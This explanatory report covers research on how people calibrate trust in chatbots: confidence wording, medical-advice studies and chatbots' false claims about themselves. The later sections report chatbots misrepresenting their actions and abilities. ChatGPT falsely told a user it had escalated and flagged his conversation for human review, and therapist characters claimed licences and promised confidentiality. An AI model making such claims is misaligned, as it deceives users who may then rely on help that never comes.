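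| Model | People's calibration error: ordinary wording | Matched wording | People's AUC: ordinary wording | Matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With GPT-4o mini, people's calibration error even fell below the model's own 0.141, although a discrimination gap remained for every model.

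Participants saw all three levels of certainty whatever the model's confidence, rather than using a chatbot that matched its wording to its confidence. The researchers afterwards kept only the ratings where wording and confidence matched. For GPT-3.5, "I am not sure" counted as a match when confidence was 65% or less, and "I am sure" when it was more than 75%.

The researchers picked these cutoffs because they gave the best results on the same data, so the table overstates how well the method works. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried, GPT-3.5's calibration error was 0.203 and its AUC was 0.649. Both figures are still better than those for ordinary wording, but the improvement is only a little more than half of what the table shows.

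The instructions may also have changed more than the tone of the explanations. When asked to explain why it was not sure of answer A, GPT-3.5 once ended by giving D as the correct answer, which would make any reader doubtful. A third experiment, with 81 people, largely deals with this problem by having the models rewrite their original explanations to sound more or less sure. People's AUC rose to 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM 2.

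Although matched wording made participants' confidence better calibrated, it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not help someone find a better one. Outside the experiment, they could have looked the question up or asked somebody, so the warning would probably be more useful.

Matching a chatbot's wording to its confidence also helps readers only as far as that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that models' AUC, which measures this separation, is usually between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. At that level, a model would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. A chatbot that hedged on nearly all its mistakes would therefore also hedge on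 many right answers.

### Why the wording doesn't match already

Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why models sound surer than their probabilities warrant. First, developers train chatbots partly on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones, so training may favour persuasive text. Second, once a model has given an answer, it may be most likely to continue with text that supports it.

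Later work fits the second explanation. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), every model tested was more confident in an answer presented as its own than in one presented as the user's. A tendency to agree with users would, on its own, have produced the opposite result.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked inside three openly available models. They found one internal signal that tracked whether an answer was accurate, but a separate signal governed how much confidence the model stated. When they adjusted the second signal to match the first, stated confidence corresponded to accuracy much better.

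*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same problem in newer reasoning models. It also found that different ways of measuring a model's internal confidence give substantially different results for the same piece of reasoning, so the size of the calibration gap depends partly on which measure a researcher chooses.

### Chatbots' estimates of their own performance

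A user could ask the chatbot how sure it is instead of guessing from the wording. In the Psychonomic Society's *The overconfidence of LLMs*, the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer describes trying this with opinion articles he hoped to publish. He asked GPT which publications had at least a 30% chance of accepting his work and sent articles to the ones it named, but only about 5% accepted.

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, ran five studies of how confident chatbots and people are in their own answers. Participants predicted American football results and Oscar winners, guessed what sketches depicted, and answered two sets of trivia questions that were hard or impossible to look up. In the last three studies, both groups estimated their scores before and after the task, without learning which answers were right. The people did not judge the chatbots' performance,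 so the results concern how well a chatbot judges itself, not what readers infer from its answers.

| Task | Who | Average score | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
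| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in 20, then raised its estimate of its score to 14. Most of the chatbots were overconfident, but Sonnet underestimated its trivia score. Across the five studies, the chatbots' estimates of their overall scores were more accurate than people's in 13 of 24 comparisons, less accurate in seven and about as accurate in four.

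Haiku's estimates improved in both studies that included it, while people's did not improve on the trivia in the table. Bittel therefore oversimplifies in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon news release, by reporting that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations after a task. The chatbot results also call for some caution because the researchers ran the same few models repeatedly, and repeated runs tend to give similar answers.

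Whether a chatbot is surer of its right answers than of its wrong ones matters more to users. The chatbots' AUC, which measures this, ranged from 0.48 to 0.65 on the trivia in the table. It was about 0.75 on the sketches, even for Gemini, though Gemini got too few right for its figure to be reliable. Trent Cash still suggests in the news release that people ask a chatbot how confident it is when the question is important. If it admits doubt, that is a good reason not to trust the answer, but a confident reply should not reassure them.

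Tests of other models have had broadly similar results. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to state their confidence on several kinds of question. The models' confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic problems and underconfident on easier science questions. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die. On average, they put the chance of being within a year at 34%, but it was about 10%.

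The reasoning models were much better calibrated on the life-expectancy questions as a whole. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average score was 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the ordinary chat models. This suggests that calibration can improve as models do, but it has not improved on every task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on one narrow task, judging the age of an author. For five of them, stated confidence did not usefully indicate whether an answer was right.

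### Does a more accurate chatbot reduce overtrust?

Today's models make far fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 on the kind of questions Steyvers and colleagues used. If people's confidence stayed the same, the improved accuracy alone would reduce average overtrust and could turn it into undertrust. The readers in the earlier example gave every answer an 85% chance of being right. They would be perfectly calibrated if the model were right 85% of the time, and ten points too pessimistic if it were right 95% of the time.

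An average like this can hide errors in both directions. Imagine a newer model that answers 1,000 questions, of which 900 are easy and 100 are hard:

| Questions | Right | Readers' confidence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 easy | 99% | 85% | 14 points too low |
| 100 hard | 60% | 85% | 25 points too high |

The model is right about 95% of the time, so the readers now underrate it overall. They may waste effort checking easy answers and still accept mistakes on the hard ones. Higher accuracy would have reduced overtrust and shifted it to harder questions, but also created undertrust.

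The example assumes that readers cannot tell which questions are hard for the model, and there is some evidence for that. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research showing that people form beliefs about what a model knows much as they do about other people. Someone who sees a friend correct grammar, for example, will expect the friend to write well. But a question that would stump a person may be easy for a chatbot, and vice versa.

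*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found this kind of undertrust. When the chatbot's answer was correct, people who thought the question would be hard for the chatbot were much more likely to reject the answer and so get the question wrong. People who trusted chatbots more did better in these cases.

Experience could correct such beliefs, but only if users find out whether the answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with newer models than those in Steyvers and colleagues' study. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a chosen answer. In the first four conversations, that answer was always right, right half the time or always wrong. The researchers measured how often the model persuaded people in the fifth.

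When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed models that had given four right answers in a row 67% of the time and models that had given four wrong ones 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a better record did not make people more likely to follow a model.

These experiments measured reliance, not people's estimates of accuracy, so they do not replicate the earlier study. The models were also assigned answers to argue for, on questions chosen because people found them difficult. An ordinary mistake may be easier to notice than a deliberate argument for a false answer. But the results suggest that people who never see the right answers won't notice when a chatbot improves, either.

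In another experiment, Jones and colleagues found that people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65% of the time. This supports Gulati and Oliver's claim that people trust chatbots more readily, at least when the human adviser is a stranger in an experiment. Trust in the AI started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

Using a chatbot more will not necessarily provide that evidence. In three studies with 2,691 participants, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimated how much time AI saved them on simple tasks, and that their estimates got worse after they used it. Time is easier to check than accuracy because people can measure it with a clock.

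## Medical advice: a capable model and a less successful user

People who ask a chatbot about a symptom have a harder task than the participants who judged GPT-3.5's exam answers, because they have to write the question themselves, choosing which details to mention, and then work out which of the chatbot's suggestions fits. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested how well people do this. The study was first posted as *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. The models did well when the researchers gave them the facts directly. People who used the same models did no better than people without them at choosing the right level of care, and worse at naming what might be wrong.

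### Ten scenarios and four groups

Between August and October 2024, the Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each of them up to two of ten medical scenarios. The conditions ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Each scenario included details that didn't matter, so participants had to pick out the ones that did. They answered two questions as if they were the patient:

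- **What level of care do you need?** The options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right answer for each scenario.
- **Which medical conditions did you consider relevant?** An answer was correct if at least one condition appeared on a list drawn from four other doctors' diagnoses.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups and collected 600 answers from each. Three groups used chatbots, one based on GPT-4o, one on Llama 3 and one on Command R+. Command R+ searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions directly to the models.

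| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relevant condition:** model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| **Right level of care:** model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant using the model | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

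The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that a little under half of the control group succeeded. The four groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care. Together they were right 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and all four tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

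The scoring exaggerates the gap between models and people on conditions. One match was enough and wrong guesses were not penalized, so a model that lists several possibilities has an advantage over a person who writes down one or two. Level of care is a fairer comparison because models and people each had to choose a single option. The models alone averaged 56% on that question, and Llama 3 was not significantly better than the people using it. These models were much better at naming illnesses than at deciding how quickly a patient needed help.

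In a public summary of the study, Bean and colleagues write that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. That is true for naming conditions, but chatbot users did about as well as everyone else at choosing the level of care.

### Where the right answers went missing

The first problem was that participants often left out information when describing their symptoms. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that in 16 the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could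 be the cause, which limited what the chatbot was likely to suggest.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail. In two others, a model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot recommended Australia's emergency number to a participant in the UK.

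Two people given the brain-haemorrhage scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It sent one to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the user sent to emergency care had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Bean and colleagues present the different advice as inconsistency, but the other user had left out an important warning sign. The advice to lie down was still dangerous, because the remaining symptoms warranted urgent care, or at least a question about how the headache began.

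The final drop in accuracy came after the chatbot had suggested a correct condition. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but no more than about a third of participants' final answers included one. On average, the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking 1.33 of the chatbot's suggestions at random would have given about 0.45 correct conditions, and participants averaged about 0.51. They chose only slightly better than chance, much like the people who struggled to tell GPT-3.5's right answers from its wrong ones.

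Some users handled the chatbot well. One noticed that it had misread the symptoms, corrected it and reached the right conclusion. Another appears to have held back some information on purpose, then used it to test the chatbot's suggestions.

### What a test score tells a user

Developers often cite scores on medical exams as evidence that a model is good at medicine. Bean and colleagues tested their three models on 236 questions from MedQA, a widely used set based on licensing exams. They chose questions about the same conditions as their scenarios. The models mostly passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

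The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated patients, instructing GPT-4o to play someone without medical knowledge who consults one of the three chatbots. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their scores also did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A language model playing a patient probably describes symptoms more completely than a person does, and may make better use of another model's answers.

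A good exam score shows that a model can usually find the right answer when an expert has already selected the relevant facts. It does not guarantee that a user will supply those facts, that the chatbot will ask for them or that the user will recognise the right answer among several. A low score is still a good reason to avoid a model.

### Would less trust have helped?

Overtrust explains only some of these failures. Someone who accepts a wrong diagnosis because "the AI seemed pretty confident", as one participant put it, would do better to trust the chatbot less. But sceptical users can forget to mention where the pain is just as easily as trusting ones. Participants who left out a correct suggestion needed to rely on the chatbot more, or at least to know which suggestion to rely on. Distrust over privacy could even lead users to withhold symptoms, giving the chatbot less information to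 work with.

After the task, GPT-4o's users showed one sign of overtrust. They were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had done no better at choosing the level of care and worse at identifying conditions. Users of the other two models did not differ from the control group on this question. GPT-4o's users may have thought the conversation helped them more than it did.

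A person can also understand a model's abilities and still misjudge how well it will help them. Someone who has read that a chatbot passed a medical licensing exam may know exactly how good it is at exams, yet expect the same accuracy from a hurried message about stomach pain. Their trust is well calibrated only if it matches how the chatbot performs with the kind of description they can give.

### Accurate and inaccurate answers side by side

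Participants in Bean and colleagues' study had to get answers from a chatbot themselves. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) instead showed people finished answers. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, answer them. Four doctors rated 56% of the AI's answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

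In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions with one answer apiece, drawn from 30 doctors' answers, 30 accurate AI answers and 30 inaccurate ones. Nothing indicated who had written an answer or whether it was accurate. Participants said whether they thought it was valid and rated the other items from 1 to 5:

| | Doctor's answer | Accurate AI answer | Inaccurate AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
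| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

People rated the accurate AI answers slightly above the inaccurate ones, but they judged 87% of the inaccurate ones valid. They were about as willing to follow one kind of answer as another, and the differences in willingness were not statistically significant. Their trust was poorly calibrated because it barely fell when accuracy did, so "overtrust" is a fair description.

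The danger is harder to judge because the answers classed as inaccurate included doubtful ones as well as plainly wrong ones. An answer could fall into that group because three of the four doctors marked it "maybe". Participants were also imagining themselves as the patient, and someone with a real symptom might read more carefully or be more anxious to believe the answer.

Shekar and colleagues also report a separate experiment in which participants could not tell AI answers from doctors' answers, guessing the source correctly only 50% to 53% of the time. Telling right answers from wrong ones is a different and more useful skill, since a patient gains little from knowing who wrote a sound answer.

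In a third experiment, people trusted accurate AI answers more when the researchers labelled them as a doctor's work than as AI's. The doctors who rated answers showed a stronger bias against AI. Those who knew the source rated the AI's answers as less accurate than the doctors', while the ratings from those who didn't know showed no significant difference.

### Tests of newer models and health products

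Today's models are much better than GPT-3 or GPT-4o, and some companies now offer products made for health questions. The best-known test of one is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). It used 60 written cases, each in 16 versions, to test how well OpenAI's ChatGPT Health performs triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. In 52% of its responses to emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

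The figure comes from 64 responses to four cases, which covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). It therefore does not mean that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, ChatGPT Health never recommended too little care.

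The answer format matters too. The original study required a single letter from A to D and forbade clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the same 60 cases through six other leading models. With the original format, the models recommended too little care in 17% of responses to the four emergency cases. When the team rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, this rose to 50%. All of those errors, however, were advice to see a doctor the same day, which falls between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "now" on the original scale.

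Many of the free answers also told patients to seek emergency care if they had some further symptom. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that chatbots normally give conditional advice like this, and that a single-message test cannot score it. According to Daily Briefing (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson defended ChatGPT Health in a similar way, saying that people are meant to ask follow-up questions and give more context.

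This objection to the test is reasonable, but it offers patients little reassurance. Bean and colleagues' participants could send as many messages as they liked and still left out information. Conditional advice also relies on patients to check their own symptoms correctly. *CARE-Bench* (2026) gives an example from ChatGPT-5.5, whose long reply to a dizzy user mixed self-care tips with emergency warnings and put the most important question at the end.

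Newer models do fairly well on their own. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 gave an acceptable triage recommendation in 89% of responses to questions about breathing problems, and Grok 4.1 in 75%. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little care 8% of the time and Grok 22%. These scores are again for models alone, so they don't measure how well a frightened person with chest pain would do with the same model.

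### Chatbots that ask the questions

Doctors ask questions because they don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif et al., 2026) tested whether a chatbot could do the same. The study randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, while the other four interviewed the user before listing possible diagnoses.

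The researchers compared these lists with the diagnoses that 1,228 participants reported receiving from a clinician. The interviewing chatbots were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let users lead. This suggests that chatbots can reduce the first loss in Bean and colleagues' study by asking users for the details they leave out.

The chatbots' lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations. But the doctors could not ask their own questions, so the result does not show that the chatbots would beat a doctor in a consultation.

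The study measured whether a chatbot's top five diagnoses included the right one, not what users concluded from the list. A user would still have to choose among the five, and participants in Bean and colleagues' study were poor at choosing from even two or three.

Google researchers found a similar benefit when people used a chatbot to prepare for a doctor's appointment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain chatbot with structured versions that gathered background, explained what to expect and drew up questions for the doctor. Among users who answered a survey afterwards, 74% of those with the structured versions felt prepared, against 57% of those with the plain one. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the conversations also rated the structured versions as more thorough. But the doctors'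 ratings did not significantly correlate with the users', so feeling well prepared is little evidence that the preparation was good.

Both studies compared one chatbot with another, and neither included a group that didn't use one. They show how to build a better chatbot, but not whether using one is better than a web search.

### Assisted users who did better

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial with 68 participants. Students who used a language model diagnosed correctly 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with the model were right, and none of the others were.

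Medical students know which findings matter and can recognise a plausible diagnosis, which may be why they avoided the losses that ordinary users suffered. The disease was also one few students would have thought of unaided, whereas Bean and colleagues chose common conditions that their control group could often name or look up. A chatbot may therefore help even ordinary users more with unusual illnesses, though Bean and colleagues did not test that. Medical knowledge doesn't guarantee a large benefit, since in an earlier study cited by Bean and colleagues, doctors with a language model did only marginally better than doctors without one.

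Some evidence from patients is also encouraging. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which patients were less uncertain and used healthcare more appropriately after using an AI platform to assess their symptoms. Improving on a patient's first idea is useful, but searching a good health website might have done that too.

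### Compared with a web search or no care

*CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 KFF survey in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to seek care. GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) reports on an *Annals of Internal Medicine* commentary arguing that this habit reflects poor access to healthcare, not just a preference for technology. If so, seeing a doctor may not be a realistic alternative for these people.

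Web searches have faults that chatbots could correct. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* describes online health information as fragmented and hard for ordinary people to evaluate, and notes that search results can make people more anxious by highlighting severe or unlikely illnesses. A chatbot can combine information into one explanation, tailor it to the user's details and answer follow-up questions.

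Bean and colleagues' results count against this argument, because their control group mostly searched the web and was better at naming conditions than the chatbot users. But many in the control group used the NHS website, which is free, reliable and written for patients. People who search in a country or language without such a site might gain more from a chatbot. The models were also from 2024, and one that interviews its users might have done better.

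People may follow a chatbot's health advice less readily than a website's. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. About half of the 63 had followed the advice and only about a fifth had checked it elsewhere. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites. The figures are rough because so few respondents had used chatbots, but they suggest that some people ignore a chatbot's advice without checking whether it was right.

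Even imperfect advice could be worth having for someone who would otherwise get no help, especially if it identifies an emergency. It could also do harm by reassuring someone who would otherwise have gone to hospital out of worry. All four groups in Bean and colleagues' study had some source of information, so the study does not show which effect is larger. The benefit also depends on whether the person can act on the advice. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added obstacles such as a lack of insurance or transport to their cases, ChatGPT Health's recommendations did not change significantly. That is medically sound, since an obstacle does not make an illness less urgent, but advice to see a doctor is not enough for a patient who cannot reach one.

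## Chatbots that promise what they cannot do

The interviewees who thought HIPAA covered their chats came to that belief on their own. In other cases, the chatbot misleads the user by offering a refund the company does not give, claiming to have filed a report, or promising a therapist's confidentiality. People have some reason to accept such statements, since even a shop assistant who struggles with long division knows whether the shop gives refunds. But a chatbot may be wrong about something as basic as whether it can send an email, even if it is excellent at mathematics.

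### Why a chatbot can be wrong about itself

A language model tends to produce probable text, and training makes helpful-sounding replies especially probable. If a tenant asks a chatbot for a reminder the day before an eviction hearing, "I'll remind you on Tuesday" is a natural reply. But the reminder will arrive only if the app has a scheduling tool and the model has used it.

A model has three main sources of information about itself:

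- **Its training text.** Most of this predates the model, so it describes older models and other companies' products.
- **Instructions that the provider or app developer places before the conversation.** These may list the available tools but omit the privacy policy.
- **The conversation.** This includes the chatbot's own earlier replies, even if they were wrong.

The same model may run in one app that gives it access to past chats and in another that doesn't, so it cannot identify which app it is in from training alone.

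A model's account of its own reasoning is also unreliable. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model instead described carrying the one, the method children learn at school. Models can sometimes detect their own internal states, but in a later Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed a concept that researchers had planted in its internal activity only about 20% of the time.

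Developers can largely keep a chatbot from promising what it cannot do with its tools and memory by giving the model an up-to-date description of both. If nobody has supplied the facts, the model may guess.

### The refund Air Canada's chatbot offered

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known case of a company paying for its chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for grieving relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

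Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for $1,630.36 (all sums are in Canadian dollars) and applied for a partial refund within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel, though an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also said the chatbot's message had linked to a page with the correct policy. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called the first argument "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He considered the chatbot just part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason why Moffatt should have trusted the linked page more than the chatbot, or checked one part of the site against another.

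Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care but carelessly gave misleading information, and Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, less than the $880 claimed, mainly because taxes and airport charges would have applied to the cheaper fares too. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

Air Canada's chatbot was probably not a large language model. Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the airline never told the tribunal how it worked. Someone may have typed the wrong policy into a script. The case is poor evidence of how language models fail, but Rivers's reasoning does not depend on the technology. Business Law Today notes that the ruling did not come from a court, but treats it as a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools.

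The ruling made the chatbot's statement something like a guarantee, because Air Canada had to pay Moffatt for the error. But he waited 15 months for the decision, and many customers would give up on a few hundred dollars before then.

### The report ChatGPT never filed

Allan Brooks, a Canadian who runs a recruiting business, asked ChatGPT to explain pi in May 2025. Over the next three weeks, it convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption behind global payments. The conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). Brooks had no history of mental illness. He stopped believing in his discoveries after he described them to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were real at close to 0%.

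Brooks then asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI so that the company could protect other users. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later read the transcripts with Brooks's permission and published an analysis. Wilkins, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*, and another article from Futurism set out what Adler found:

| What ChatGPT told Brooks | What it could do |
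|---|---|
| It would "escalate this conversation internally right now" | It could not trigger a human review |
| His distress had automatically raised a flag | It could not see whether OpenAI's systems had flagged anything |
| It had also raised a flag "manually" | It had no means of doing so |

When Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT replied that the conversation was now "marked for human review as a high-severity incident" and listed the kinds of harm under investigation. These details were not evidence that it had filed a report, but they probably made its story more convincing. In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations similarly raised people's confidence.

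Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and understood that ChatGPT lacked this ability, but its replies were so adamant that he began to doubt what he knew and asked the company whether ChatGPT had since gained it. OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT had not.

Brooks also contacted OpenAI's support staff directly. Nolan reports that their replies were largely generic or misdirected and included advice about personalisation settings. Brooks is suing OpenAI. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on his behalf, quotes a support agent who eventually acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards".

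An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress by directing them to professional help and encouraging breaks during long sessions. Those changes might help someone in Brooks's position, but they do not address the false claim about reporting, which ChatGPT could also make to a calm user who asks it to pass on a complaint.

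At one point in their complaint, Brooks's lawyers make a similar mistake about what OpenAI knew. They treat ChatGPT's list of the episode's effects on him, including skipped meals and calls to security agencies, as a sign that OpenAI was aware of his condition. But ChatGPT could have taken those details from Brooks's own messages without any employee reading them. A few paragraphs later, the lawyers correctly argue that ChatGPT made up its account of what OpenAI's safety teams were doing.

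By Rivers's reasoning, OpenAI should be responsible for what ChatGPT tells users about OpenAI. A claim based only on the imaginary report would be hard to win, because Brooks wrote to the company himself and so lost little by believing ChatGPT. The danger is greater for users who believe help is coming and contact nobody.

It is unclear how often chatbots promise things they cannot do. Paech, Lin and Haber (2026) analysed the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, but many of them came from a support group, so the sample cannot show how common these conversations are.

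### Therapist characters that promise confidentiality

Chatbots also make false promises when they play a professional. Character.AI users create characters for others to talk to, including many that claim to be therapists. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) tested four popular therapist characters and one psychiatrist character for two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America. A researcher posed as an adult with anxiety and depression who disliked their medication, and exchanged roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character.

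When the researcher asked the five chatbots whether they would share what they were told, all of them promised to keep it private. The psychiatrist character replied that everything would stay "within these walls" unless the user consented or somebody was at risk of harm. Human therapists often explain confidentiality and its exceptions in much the same way, and the model presumably learned the wording from them. But the character could not guarantee privacy, because the company's terms gave the company broad rights over the conversation.

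A user of one therapist character, called North, could read several conflicting statements:

| Where it appeared | What it told the user |
|---|---|
| North's profile | North is "a licensed therapist" |
| A warning that vanished once the chat began | This is not a real person or a licensed professional |
| A line below the text box | Treat everything it says as fiction |
| North's reply about privacy | "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" |
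| Character.AI's terms of service | The company may distribute and commercialise what users submit |

The test was small, and both groups campaign for stricter rules. All five characters ran on the same default model, so their answers are closer to one result repeated five times than to five independent results. But the promises plainly contradicted the company's written terms, and the researcher got them just by asking directly. Hengesbach and Winters add that chatbots on both Character.AI and Meta's platforms have falsely claimed to be licensed in conversations with journalists and campaigners.

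In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues studied a wider range of models over 18 months, ending in October 2024. Seven peer counsellors trained in cognitive behavioural therapy wrote instructions meant to make versions of GPT, Claude and Llama follow its methods. They tested the instructed models on themselves in 110 sessions and discussed the results in weekly meetings. The researchers also simulated sessions by having a model rewrite the counsellor's replies in public transcripts of human counselling. Three licensed psychologists examined 27 of these simulated sessions for ethical violations.

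The researchers sorted what the counsellors and psychologists noticed into 15 risks, several of which involve a chatbot misrepresenting what it is or can do. It may fail to recognise the limits of its competence and fail to refer the user to someone qualified, or it may build trust by talking about itself as if it were a person. One psychologist said that a therapist might mention their own sleepless nights to reassure a patient who can't sleep. A chatbot has no such experiences, but one of the Character.AI therapist chatbots told the researcher "I've been there too" about medication that did not seem to fit.

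The practitioners considered any self-reference by the model deceptive. This goes too far, because taken literally it would rule out "I cannot contact the emergency services", which a user in danger may need to read. "I'm sorry to hear that" is a convention that probably misleads few people, but a claim to hold a licence is a statement of fact that could persuade someone to follow the chatbot's medical advice.

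The study had no real patients and did not compare the models with human counsellors, so it cannot show how often chatbots do harm or whether they behave worse than people. In *New study*, Brown University's news release about the research, lead author Zainab Iftikhar acknowledges that human therapists can have the same faults, but argues that accountability sets them apart from chatbots.

### Laws on implied credentials

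California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, gives licensing boards some power over chatbots. The state already barred unlicensed people from using terms that imply a licence to practise a health profession. AB 489 extends that ban to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such terms in its advertising or in how it works. It also prohibits language implying that a licensed human is providing the care or advice. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation.

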